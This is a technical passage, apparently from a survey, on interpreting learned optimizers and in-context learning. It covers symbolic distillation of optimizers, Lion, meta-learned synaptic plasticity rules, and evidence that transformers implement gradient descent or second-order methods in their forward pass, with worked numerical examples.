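The rule takes the recent values of each of the three input features f, softly clips them at a size set by γ, and adds them up with fitted weights W. Zheng and colleagues report an R² of 0.88 for this formula and consider that high enough to confirm it. The formula leaves 12% of the variation unexplained, so its typical error is about a third of the typical spread of the updates (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). The same R² could result from small random errors, which mostly cancel over a run, or from systematic errors in a few important situations.

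A formula can also fail when it runs by itself, because it was fitted to samples from training runs that the network controlled. Each update changes the parameters and therefore the next gradient, so small errors in the formula gradually lead to situations that the samples did not cover. Zheng and colleagues used distilled formulas of different complexity to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, to sort pictures into ten classes. Formulas of complexity 10 and 100 reached 93.5% and 95.4% accuracy, but one of complexity 200 reached 12%, barely better than guessing, which they attribute to overfitting.

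The 95.4% isn't strong evidence that the formula matches the network either. Zheng and colleagues first retuned the formula's coefficients on the large classifier, so the final rule keeps the distilled formula's form but not its numbers. Before retuning, the formula reached 91.3%. Well-tuned gradient descent with momentum reached 95.31% on the same task, so high accuracy shows that the formula is a good optimizer but is only weak evidence that it is the same optimizer as the network.

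The form of the rule is better supported than its coefficients. Zheng and colleagues trained this optimizer on three different problems, and distillation gave the same form across problems and random seeds. For the LSTM on raw gradients, distillation gave a quite different formula for each problem, one of which looked like Adam with some clipping. The LSTM may have learned three different rules, or the search may have settled on different approximations.

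Later work suggests that the method does not scale well to more inputs. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to learned components of reinforcement learning systems. It worked for a learned part of the training objective with seven inputs, all derived from just two quantities. It struggled with an optimizer that had eight inputs, although that optimizer was already weak. With four more inputs, including training progress and layer depth, the search returned almost constant formulas that failed badly at training. They did not attempt recurrent optimizers with many inputs, because a 20-step window would have required more than 380 variables. Even where the search succeeded, the formulas contained so many constants that it was hard to see how they behaved. Celo2 would be a difficult case by this standard because, although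 its network is tiny, it has more than twice as many inputs as the optimizer on which the search failed.

### Searching for formulas directly

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched directly for an optimizer written as a program, instead of using a neural network as the optimizer. Each program is a list of simple assignments that can use 45 mathematical functions. The search starts with copies of AdamW. In each round, it picks two programs at random, copies the better one, and inserts, deletes or changes a statement in the copy. It scores each program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes. The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Starting from a good optimizer helped a great deal. The best of more than two million randomly generated programs was still much worse than AdamW.

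Many programs did well on the small models and then failed on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues tested the survivors on tasks 10 and then 100 times the size. The optimizer they chose is called Lion:

uₜ = sign(β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α (uₜ + λ θₜ₋₁)

mₜ = β₂ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ

The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and λ sets the weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by α at each step. With two coefficients, the momentum m can average over about 100 steps while the current gradient still gets a weight of 0.1 in the update. Lion stores one number per parameter, half as many as Adam.

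Lion is easy to read partly because people edited it. Even after redundant lines were automatically removed, the program the search produced still clipped the gradient, took its arcsine, and computed a hyperbolic cosine that had no effect. Chen and colleagues removed the clipping and the arcsine after finding that performance did not suffer. They also merged two averaging steps, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109, into one. The two original steps were equivalent to a running average with a coefficient of 0.997. Rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 gives Lion's coefficient of 0.99, which shortens the average's memory from roughly 330 steps to 100.

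Lion's formula is the optimizer itself, so unlike a formula distilled from a network, it cannot misdescribe the network it came from. Even with the whole rule written in three lines, though, it is not settled why Lion works. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sign function adds noise that helps the trained model generalize. As evidence, they note that an image classifier trained with Lion had a higher error on its training data than one trained with AdamW, but was about 2% more accurate on new images. They found no significant difference between the two optimizers on some large language and image-text datasets.

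*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, but kept Adam-style terms as well. The resulting rule replaces Adam's correction for averages that start at zero with a warm-up period, which also compensates for unreliable averages early in training.

In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents propose optimizers in a restricted programming language, with a compiler to reject malformed ones. Their best rule, RS-MR, modifies Muon for weight matrices. It evens out the rows of the momentum matrix before orthogonalizing it, applies a damping factor, and then scales each block of the update according to how well it agrees with the current gradient. When used to train a language model with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 steps, RS-MR reached a loss of 0.798 bits per byte of text, compared with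 0.803 for Muon, 0.898 for AdamW and 0.920 for Lion. Li and colleagues say that the theoretical reason for the improvement over Muon is still open, though the formula narrows it down a little. Before clipping, the damping factor is 1 + 0.3σ(z), where σ is a sigmoid and z is never negative, so it lies between 1.15 and 1.3. Dividing by it does little more than lower the learning rate slightly, so the other changes are likelier sources of the gain.

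*Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (Finkelstein and Brum, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that good formulas are plentiful. Finkelstein and Brum searched for formulas built from the ingredients of standard optimizers and tested them on 30 combinations of a small neural network and a function for it to learn. In 25 of these, they found at least one formula that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. In 14, the search ended with 100 such formulas. Many were algebraically different but performed about equally well. The tests were very small, with ten passes through the data, and had yet to be repeated with different random seeds, so some formulas may have done well by chance.

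### Readable rules for changing synapses

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with plasticity rules, which describe how the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, changes with their activity. Experiments on single synapses constrain these rules, but whole networks that use the resulting models rarely learn anything useful. Several groups have therefore turned to meta-learning, with the plasticity rule as the inner loop.

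Confavreux, Zenke and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-learning approach to (re)discover plasticity rules that carve a desired function*, wrote the rule as a polynomial in the activity x of the sending neuron, the activity y of the receiving neuron, and the synaptic weight w:

Δw = η Σ A_{abc} xᵃ yᵇ wᶜ, with a, b and c each equal to 0, 1 or 2

This gives 27 coefficients for the outer loop to adjust. The goal was a rule that aligns a neuron's weights with the direction in which its inputs vary most. One known solution is Oja's rule, Δw = η(xy − y²w), which uses only two of the 27 terms. Starting from random coefficients, the search found Oja's rule with up to 100 input neurons. In a larger network, it recovered two known rules at once, up to a constant factor.

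In *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways*, Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023) searched for an unknown learning rule. Standard training sends errors backward through connections that mirror the forward ones, and no one has found this arrangement in the brain. Fixed random backward connections also work, but deep networks learn slowly with them. They built a rule as a weighted sum of candidate terms, shared it across all synapses, and penalized the size of the coefficients to drive most of them to zero. In the 2022 preprint, the full set of terms comes close to the accuracy of standard training after about 300 rounds of the outer loop, and the final rule keeps three of them. Even with three terms, the preprint treats explaining why the rule helps as a separate task.

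These rules are readable because the researchers chose a short list of meaningful terms and the search could only return combinations of them. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, similarly evolved compact expressions so that people could understand the results. This is a sensible way to find usable rules, but it can't show that learned rules are naturally simple. A penalty that favors few terms will also tend to keep one of two overlapping mechanisms and discard the other.

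Confavreux and colleagues found a clear example of many rules doing the same job when they moved to a more realistic neuron that fires in discrete spikes. They wanted a rule for its inhibitory synapses that would keep it firing at 5 times per second (5 Hz). Their rule has six parameters, but at equilibrium a single equation connects them:

output rate = −α · input rate / (β + h · input rate)

Here α sets the weight change for each incoming spike, β sets it for each outgoing spike, and h combines the four parameters that depend on both neurons being active. Suppose α = −1 and the inputs fire at 10 Hz. Three different rules then give an output of 5 Hz: one with β = 2 and h = 0, one with β = 0 and h = 0.2, and a mixture with β = 1 and h = 0.1. The rules are interchangeable only at this input rate, because with inputs at 20 Hz their outputs are 10, 5 and 6.7 Hz.

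The search mostly returned rules that relied on β. Confavreux and colleagues trace this to their setup, which gave the neuron only one simulated minute to reach its target, so slower rules scored worse. The formula it found therefore reflected the time limit as well as the task. In *Memories by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) have since applied simulation-based inference to plasticity rules for forming memories in large spiking networks. This technique estimates the range of parameter values that could produce a given result, which suits the problem better than looking for a single best rule. A longer list of terms would make the search less likely to exclude the real rule, but *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (2025) points out that rules with very many parameters are hard to optimize in spiking networks.

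If many formulas do the same job, one can be short and effective without being the correct explanation of a particular network. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a good optimizer. But finding out what a trained network or a brain is doing requires testing the candidate formulas on inputs where they give different results, such as the 20 Hz input above. Even the formula that fits best would describe only which updates the network makes, not how it computes them.

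Distillation can still support narrower claims about features that all well-fitting formulas share. For the LSTM on raw gradients, Zheng and colleagues ran the search with and without hyperbolic functions such as sinh and found formulas with nearly the same R², 0.54 and 0.53. One formula uses four recent gradients and the other uses eight, so the estimate of this LSTM's temporal perception field depends on which formula one picks. But both start with −0.02gₜ and add a correction that depends on whether the last two gradients had the same sign. These two shared features are more likely to reflect how the network computes its updates than features that appear in only one formula.

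## How can a transformer perform gradient descent in a forward pass?

A learned optimizer changes the weights of a second model. A transformer that learns from its prompt has no second model, so if it runs gradient descent, the model it fits has to exist in its activations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of linear self-attention can make exactly the same prediction as a model trained for one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

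### One attention layer as one gradient step

The prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and a query x_q whose target is missing. The model to fit is linear, ŷ = Wx, and the loss is half the average squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate α changes W by

ΔW = −(α/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, this simplifies to (α/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ, and the updated model's prediction for the query is

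ΔW x_q = (α/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

The right-hand side is also a formula for linear attention. The dot product xᵢ · x_q is the score between a key and the query, yᵢ is the value, and the output matrix multiplies the sum by α/N.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the learning rate is 0.2 and the query is 3. Both examples fit y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. The gradient at W = 0 is ½ × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5, so one step of gradient descent moves W to 0.2 × 5 = 1 and predicts 1 × 3 = 3. The attention scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the weighted sum of the targets is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2/2 = 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as gradient descent.

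A second step starts from W = 1. The errors are now −1 and −2, the gradient is ½ × (−1 × 1 − 2 × 2) = −2.5, and W moves to 1.5, which gives a prediction of 4.5. A second attention layer can take this step without the current value of W because the construction changes the data instead of the model. Adding ΔW to the weights has the same effect on the errors as leaving the weights alone and subtracting ΔW xᵢ from each target. The first layer therefore replaces the targets 2 and 4 with 1 and 2, the differences between the targets and the current predictions, and the second layer takes a gradient step on these new targets from W = 0. Its attention sum is 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction from 3 to 4.5.

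Each token holds an input and a target side by side. The layer updates all of them in the same way, including the query, whose target slot starts at 0:

| | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second example | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Query | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |
| Prediction | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The layer subtracts from every target slot, including the query's, so the query's slot ends up with the negative of the prediction. The network flips the sign at the end. The fitted weight, 1.5, does not appear in any token. The activations contain only its effects on the targets, but someone could work it out by measuring how the prediction changes with the query.

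The learning rate is part of the transformer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. In this example each step halves the remaining error, and a rate of 0.4 would have given the right answer in one step. With inputs and targets twice as large, (2, 4) and (4, 8), a rate of 0.2 would overshoot, moving W from 0 to 4 and giving a prediction of 12. Training can therefore only find a rate that is a compromise between the prompts the transformer has to handle.

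### What trained networks do

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer networks on random regression tasks with ten examples, ten input dimensions and one output. Every training step used new tasks, so the networks couldn't memorise answers. For comparison, they built a layer directly from the construction and tuned its only free parameter, the learning rate, on 10,000 tasks.

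On new tasks, the two layers made nearly identical predictions and responded in nearly the same way to small changes in the query. Their weights also matched, apart from scaling factors that cancel out in the computation. Correcting for these factors and averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss as either original. On inputs or targets larger than those in training, both layers got worse at the same rate. The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for a single application. Both it and gradient descent diverged with full-size updates, but with every update scaled down to 75%, their losses fell together for 50 steps.

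This reverse-engineering is unusually complete because it reduces the whole layer to one number. But a layer of linear self-attention can't do much else, and von Oswald and colleagues suspect that a gradient step is the best solution it can learn. Finding one there is therefore only weak evidence about what a more flexible network would learn. The match also depends on variety in the training tasks: it was almost perfect with a fixed set of more than about 2,000 tasks but failed with very small sets.

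Networks with several layers did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. They had learned to transform the inputs as well as the targets. At each layer, every input x becomes x − γXXᵀx, where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is a learned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which is a form of preconditioning. A curvature of λ in a given direction becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, for example, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so a single learning rate can suit both directions.

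Von Oswald and colleagues call this method GD++. A two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers matched it in predictions and weights. To compare GD++ with a five-layer network that had separate weights in each layer, they tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and again got almost the same predictions. But this time, averaging the network's weights with those of the construction increased the loss, and the predictions matched less well on inputs far from the training range. Whether GD++ is still gradient descent is also debatable, because it resembles second-order methods, which use information about curvature.

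Standard transformers use softmax attention, and a single softmax head could not match the gradient step. Softmax converts a score s into a weight proportional to eˢ, which is roughly 1 + s when s is small, so even an example with a score of zero contributes to the sum. A second head can remove the constant 1. If one head uses the scores s and the other uses −s, subtracting their results leaves about (1 + s) − (1 − s) = 2s. Trained two-head layers learned weights that nearly cancel in this way. They came much closer to gradient descent than one head did, but still did not match it.

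The restriction to linear models is easier to remove. If an MLP transforms the inputs before they reach the attention layer, that layer can fit a linear model to the transformed features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, with ten points per prompt. The trained transformer behaved almost exactly like an MLP whose last layer takes one gradient step on those points.

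A more serious gap is that each of these tokens already combines an input with its target, whereas in ordinary sequences they are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues presented them separately, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before its performance jumped, the output of its first layer became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. They took this as a sign that the first layer merges inputs with their targets and the second performs the gradient step.

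### From regression to next-token prediction

All of these networks were trained explicitly on regression problems, whereas language models are trained only to predict the next token. The follow-up paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024), examines whether next-token prediction can lead to the same mechanism.

The sequences in this study consist of vectors instead of words. Each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W\*, plus noise:

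sₜ₊₁ = W\* sₜ + noise

W\* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Every sequence has a new W\*, so the network cannot store it in its weights and has to estimate it from the vectors so far. Fortunately, a sequence supplies its own training examples, because each vector is the target for the one before it. A natural estimate is the matrix Φ that minimises

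Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φ s_k‖², summed over k = 1 to t − 1

and the prediction for the next vector is then Φsₜ. Von Oswald and colleagues call a network that minimises such an objective in its activations a mesa-optimizer, following Hubinger and colleagues.

The network first has to build the training pairs. In the trained transformers, heads in the first attention layer attend to the current and previous positions, regardless of what the vectors contain. After this layer, a linear probe at position 50 can recover vector 49 almost perfectly, but earlier vectors are much harder to recover. Von Oswald and colleagues call this token binding, and it is the same operation as the first half of an induction head.

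Token binding adapts to the task. In one variant, each token reveals only 5 numbers of a 15-number hidden state, so determining the next observation takes at least three observations rather than one, even without noise. In networks trained on this variant, the probe could recover the previous four observations from the current position.

After token binding, one layer of linear self-attention can take one gradient step on Lₜ for every position at once. Trained one-layer networks matched this step almost exactly when the comparison included a learned starting value of Φ. Stacking such layers works less well here than in the regression tasks because, in next-token prediction, each position can use only the positions before it. Earlier positions therefore update their targets with models fitted to less data. The combined result is biased, and theory predicts it will be slower than ordinary gradient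 descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore propose a different use for the intermediate layers. Instead of gradually correcting the targets, they precondition the current input, which means they approximate

(Σ s_k s_kᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ

where λ controls how strongly the method favors small weights. A single gradient step with this preconditioned input then gives the least-squares solution, which is the best fit to all the pairs so far. In the earlier example, the squared inputs sum to 1² + 2² = 5. Ignoring λ, the preconditioned query is 3/5 = 0.6. Multiplying it by Σ yᵢxᵢ = 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 gives 6, the right answer.

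Attention layers can't divide 3 by 5 directly, but they can approach the result, 0.6, in steps. The simplest method repeats q ← q + 0.1 × (3 − 5q). Starting from q = 0, it gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The corresponding predictions, 3, 4.5 and 5.25, match those of gradient descent in the first example, so in simple cases outputs alone can't distinguish the two methods. A faster version, Chebyshev iteration, varies the step size and adds a term similar to momentum.

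### How strong is the evidence?

The outputs fit this account well. Networks with 3 and 7 attention layers, including the softmax and MLPs of a standard transformer, predict better as the sequence gets longer. Their error falls in almost the same way as the error of the proposed method after 3 and 7 steps. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the method's settings to predict well, not to resemble the transformer, which makes the agreement more convincing. But they compared average errors, and two methods can have the same average error while making different predictions.

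Probes provide evidence about the intermediate steps. One set is used to read the next vector from each layer, and another to read the preconditioned input. Both become more accurate with depth and sequence length, in networks with linear attention and in standard transformers. The later layers therefore seem to improve the preconditioning and the prediction together. The probes for the next vector are less informative, because almost any network that predicts well should get closer to the answer from layer to layer, while there is no such general reason to expect a network to compute the preconditioned input.

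A control experiment supports this reading. When every training sequence used the same W\*, the network could memorise the matrix, and even a one-layer network did far better than a gradient step. In these networks, the probes for the preconditioned input performed worse and hardly improved with depth, and the weights had less visible structure. Thus, not every transformer trained on such sequences computes the preconditioned input.

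As a causal test, von Oswald and colleagues replaced each softmax attention layer in turn with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its recorded outputs. They did this for vectors with 4 to 60 dimensions. For sufficiently long vectors, replacing any layer from the second onward barely changed the loss. Replacing the first layer increased the loss substantially, as expected if that layer performs token binding, which depends on softmax to pick out single positions.

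This result counts against the main rival explanation, that the network acts as a full induction head and finds the past vector most similar to the current one. Selecting a close match requires the strong nonlinearity of softmax. The strategy is also poorly suited to the task, because close matches become rare as the vectors' dimension grows. Still, the experiment shows only that the later layers behave almost linearly, and linear attention can compute many things besides a preconditioned gradient step. A more specific test would change the preconditioned input inside the network and check whether the prediction changes as the equations require.

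The strongest kind of evidence is a compact replacement for the trained weights, and von Oswald and colleagues found one for networks that use only linear attention and receive ready-made pairs as input. Each head depends on two 40-by-40 matrices, or 3,200 numbers. After training, these matrices consist of blocks that are close to multiples of the identity matrix. Keeping one average value per block leaves 16 numbers per head. This reduces a six-layer network with four heads per layer from 76,800 numbers to 384, with almost the same loss. Averaging the compressed weights with the originals also leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

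Yet von Oswald and colleagues admit that this compressed form is convoluted and hard to interpret. They could not connect it exactly to the method they had proposed, so they turned to probes for the deeper networks. The 384 numbers describe the network's computation accurately enough to replace it, but nobody has explained why these particular numbers work. The description therefore fails the other requirement for understanding, that a person can follow it. The evidence that deep networks precondition their inputs and then take a gradient step comes mainly from the probes and the matching error curves.

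A mistake that this account predicts provides further evidence for it. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, a format the networks had not been trained on. The error fell as the examples accumulated, so the networks could use their learned algorithm on a new kind of task. But token binding pairs every two neighbouring tokens, so it also treats y₁ as an input with x₂ as its target, which is meaningless. Least squares run on the same mixture of real and false pairs had a similar error curve, including a brief rise before the improvement began. Language models sometimes show such a rise too, and false pairs are one possible cause. The transformers did considerably better when the researchers trained a separator token to insert between examples.

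### The mesa-layer: least squares in one step

If a stack of attention layers only approximates least squares, a single layer that solves the problem exactly should be able to replace it. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. Linear attention computes (Σ vₖ kₖᵀ) q from the values vₖ, the keys kₖ and the query q. The mesa-layer adds the missing inverse:

output = (Σ vₖ kₖᵀ) (Σ kₖ kₖᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ q

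With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, and query 3, the layer's output is 10 × 3 / (5 + 1/λ). For a very large λ the output is close to 6, and for λ = 1 it is 5, because the penalty on large weights pulls the prediction toward zero. When λ is very small, the inverse scales every direction by almost the same small factor, so the layer reduces to ordinary linear attention multiplied by that factor. The layer can update the inverse with a standard formula when a new key arrives, instead of recomputing it from scratch.

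A network with one softmax layer for token binding and one mesa-layer predicted the synthetic sequences better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as evidence for their account of the standard transformer. The evidence is fairly weak, because the mesa-layer uses least squares, which is close to the ideal method for these sequences and would do well however the transformer solved the task.

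The original mesa-layer was impractical on real text and had to process tokens one after another. In language models with about 400 million parameters, it took roughly ten times as long to train as the successor introduced in *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), and had about 23% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The newer layer solves the least-squares problems for many positions in parallel, using a standard iterative method called conjugate gradient, and can gradually forget old tokens. A language model with this layer and 1 billion parameters predicted text about as well as a transformer on average, and better than other recurrent designs, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. The transformer was still clearly better at recalling details from the prompt, with an average score of 52.3 against 41.8.

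Several of those recurrent designs also have an optimizer built in. DeltaNet, for example, takes one gradient step on each new key-value pair as it arrives. With a step size of 0.2, the pair (1, 2) moves its weight from 0 to 0.4, and (2, 4) moves it to 0.4 + 0.2 × (4 − 0.8) × 2 = 1.68, so the model would predict 5.04 for a query of 3. Finding gradient descent inside such a model would not be a discovery, because it is there by design, like momentum in VeLO. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that in a MesaNet, training determines the objectives that the layers optimize, but people wrote the optimizer. Researchers would still need to read from the weights which keys and values each layer uses, and so which regression problem it solves.

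### When training finds the gradient step

The experiments don't establish in general when training will lead to a gradient step. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for a simple case. (This is a different team from the Zheng and colleagues who distilled optimizers into formulas.) A single layer of linear self-attention predicts the next vector in a noiseless sequence xₜ₊₁ = W xₜ. W is diagonal with complex entries of size 1, so each coordinate keeps its size and turns by its own fixed angle at every step. The network has to infer these angles. Training follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from starting weights that already have a simple diagonal form.

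The condition concerns only the first vector of each sequence. The product of any coordinate and arbitrary powers of up to three others must average to zero, and certain averages of fourth and sixth powers must be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent coordinates drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero satisfy this. Under this condition, the off-diagonal weights never receive a training signal, so they stay at zero. Training then provably converges to one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from W = 0.

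The resulting optimizer can still predict badly. In a long sequence, its prediction for a coordinate of size r is about c·r² times the true value, where c comes from the learned step size. The prediction is right only if c = 1/r², but c is fixed while r varies across sequences and coordinates. For long training sequences, c approaches the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶. For a normal distribution with variance σ², that is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²). The prediction is then one fifth of the true value for a coordinate of size σ, four fifths for one of size 2σ, and nine fifths for one of size 3σ. The average ratio of prediction to true value is one fifth, and a longer prompt doesn't improve it. The fixed learning rate causes the same problem in the example with doubled inputs.

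Zheng and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the optimizer to recover the true sequence, provided the first condition holds. In effect, the learned step size has to be right for every possible starting vector. Common distributions such as the normal don't meet this condition. One that does produces vectors with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed magnitude r, so c = 1/r² is always correct. The failure on normal data is a limit of one-layer networks, and the experiments with deeper networks suggest more layers can overcome it.

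If the first condition fails, training may not lead to plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues prove this for sequences that always start with a vector of ones. In their simulations, the weight matrices developed nonzero off-diagonal entries alongside a strong diagonal, which suggests a preconditioned gradient step. They recovered the plain gradient step only by blocking changes to the off-diagonal weights. They also relaxed the assumption about starting weights in simulations. From small random weights, training kept the diagonal structure but gave different dimensions different learning rates.

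A similar departure can occur in regression tasks when layers share their weights. Ott's (2025) master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, analyzed a linear transformer that applies the same layer twice to two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the best possible weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so the update no longer points in the direction of steepest descent, even when the inputs vary equally in every direction.

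## Is it gradient descent or some other algorithm?

A single layer of linear self-attention can do little besides take a gradient step. A standard transformer has a dozen layers, softmax and MLPs, so it can implement many more algorithms, and several of them fit its behavior on regression problems about equally well.

### Which known methods give the same answers

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters only on linear regression. Each prompt contained up to about 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs and targets y = w·x, with new random weights w for each prompt. They scaled the error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Least squares reaches an error of 0 after 20 examples, because 20 noiseless equations determine 20 unknowns. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples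 and 0.0006 after 40.

The algorithm that best matches a transformer depends on the tasks it was trained on. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on problems where only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero. Its error was 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, close to the 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso, a regression method that favors solutions with few nonzero weights. Least squares cannot take advantage of this sparsity.

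In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied how noise and depth change which algorithm best matches the transformer. On noiseless eight-dimensional problems, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly and least squares by convention returns the smallest one.

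When they added noise to the targets, the best match was ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the previous section, XᵀX = 5 and Xᵀy = 10. The λ that best fit the transformer was always the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights, which is the optimal choice according to Bayesian statistics.

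The algorithm that transformers most resembled also depended on their depth. On noiseless data, one-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

Ridge regression and least squares specify which weights to return, but not how to compute them. Like ridge regression, gradient descent that stops early returns weights that are too small. In the example, two steps give 1.5, and so does ridge regression with λ = 5/3. With more input dimensions the two methods shrink the weights in somewhat different proportions, but a four-layer network that resembles ridge regression could still be taking a few gradient steps.

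Akyürek and colleagues looked for intermediate results by training probes on a network that solved four-dimensional problems. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. They were much worse at recovering Xᵀy from a control network whose tasks all had the same weights, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. This is evidence that the first network fits a model in its activations, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because all the main candidates use Xᵀy and end at the least-squares weights.

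### Newton's iteration

The least-squares weights are S⁻¹Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX. Newton's iteration, also called the Newton–Schulz method, finds the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. It starts from a rough guess M(0) and repeats

M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k)·S·M(k)

The weights at each stage are M(k)Xᵀy. In the example S is 5, so M should approach 0.2. From M(0) = 0.1, the next value is 0.2 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.15, followed by 0.1875. Multiplying each of these values by Xᵀy = 10 gives the weights in the table, which also shows the weights from gradient descent with the learning rate used earlier.

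| Stage | Gradient descent | Error left | Newton's iteration | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1/8 | 1.875 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1/16 | 1.992 | 1/256 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at every step, whereas Newton's iteration squares the fraction of error remaining. Their errors match for the first two stages, so we could not tell which one a two-layer network was running.

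Gradient descent also reaches every weight in the Newton column, but later, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. In general, if M(0) is a multiple of the identity matrix, k Newton iterations give the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps of a suitable size. The final prediction therefore cannot show which method the model uses, but the speed at which successive layers approach it might.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured this speed in a transformer trained as in Garg and colleagues' experiment. They fitted a separate linear readout to each layer to get a prediction from it. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient descent steps, gave errors most similar to each layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching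 number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

Gradient descent and Newton's iteration differ more on ill-conditioned inputs, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose S has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent removes all the error in the steep direction but only 1% of the error in the flat one. Gradient descent takes 459 steps to reduce the error in the flat direction to 1% of its original size, whereas Newton's iteration from M(0) = 0.01·I takes nine.

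Fu and colleagues gave half of the 20 input directions 100 times the variance of the others and chose new directions for every prompt. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had with evenly spread inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match the transformer. The network has only 12 layers, so this is strong evidence that it isn't running plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

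The evidence for Newton's iteration in particular is weaker, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also improved about as fast from step to step as the transformer did from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but the trained network cannot be using this construction. With 12 layers, the construction can run only four iterations, while the trained network matched about 21. The construction also doesn't use the targets until it has computed the inverse, and then takes five more layers to turn the inverse into a prediction. In the trained network, a linear readout could extract useful predictions from the middle layers, so the network must have been using the targets by then.

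*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that includes some faster than Newton's. Each step of a method of order n raises the remaining fraction of the error to the power n. Newton's method has order 2, while a third-order method would reduce the fraction from 1/2 to 1/8 and then to 1/512. Three Newton iterations per layer are equivalent to one step of order 8, so Fu and colleagues' result could also mean that each layer takes one step of a higher-order method. Giannou and colleagues found that trained transformers did better than Newton's method over the first few layers, which fits this possibility.

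### How much of the dispute is about names?

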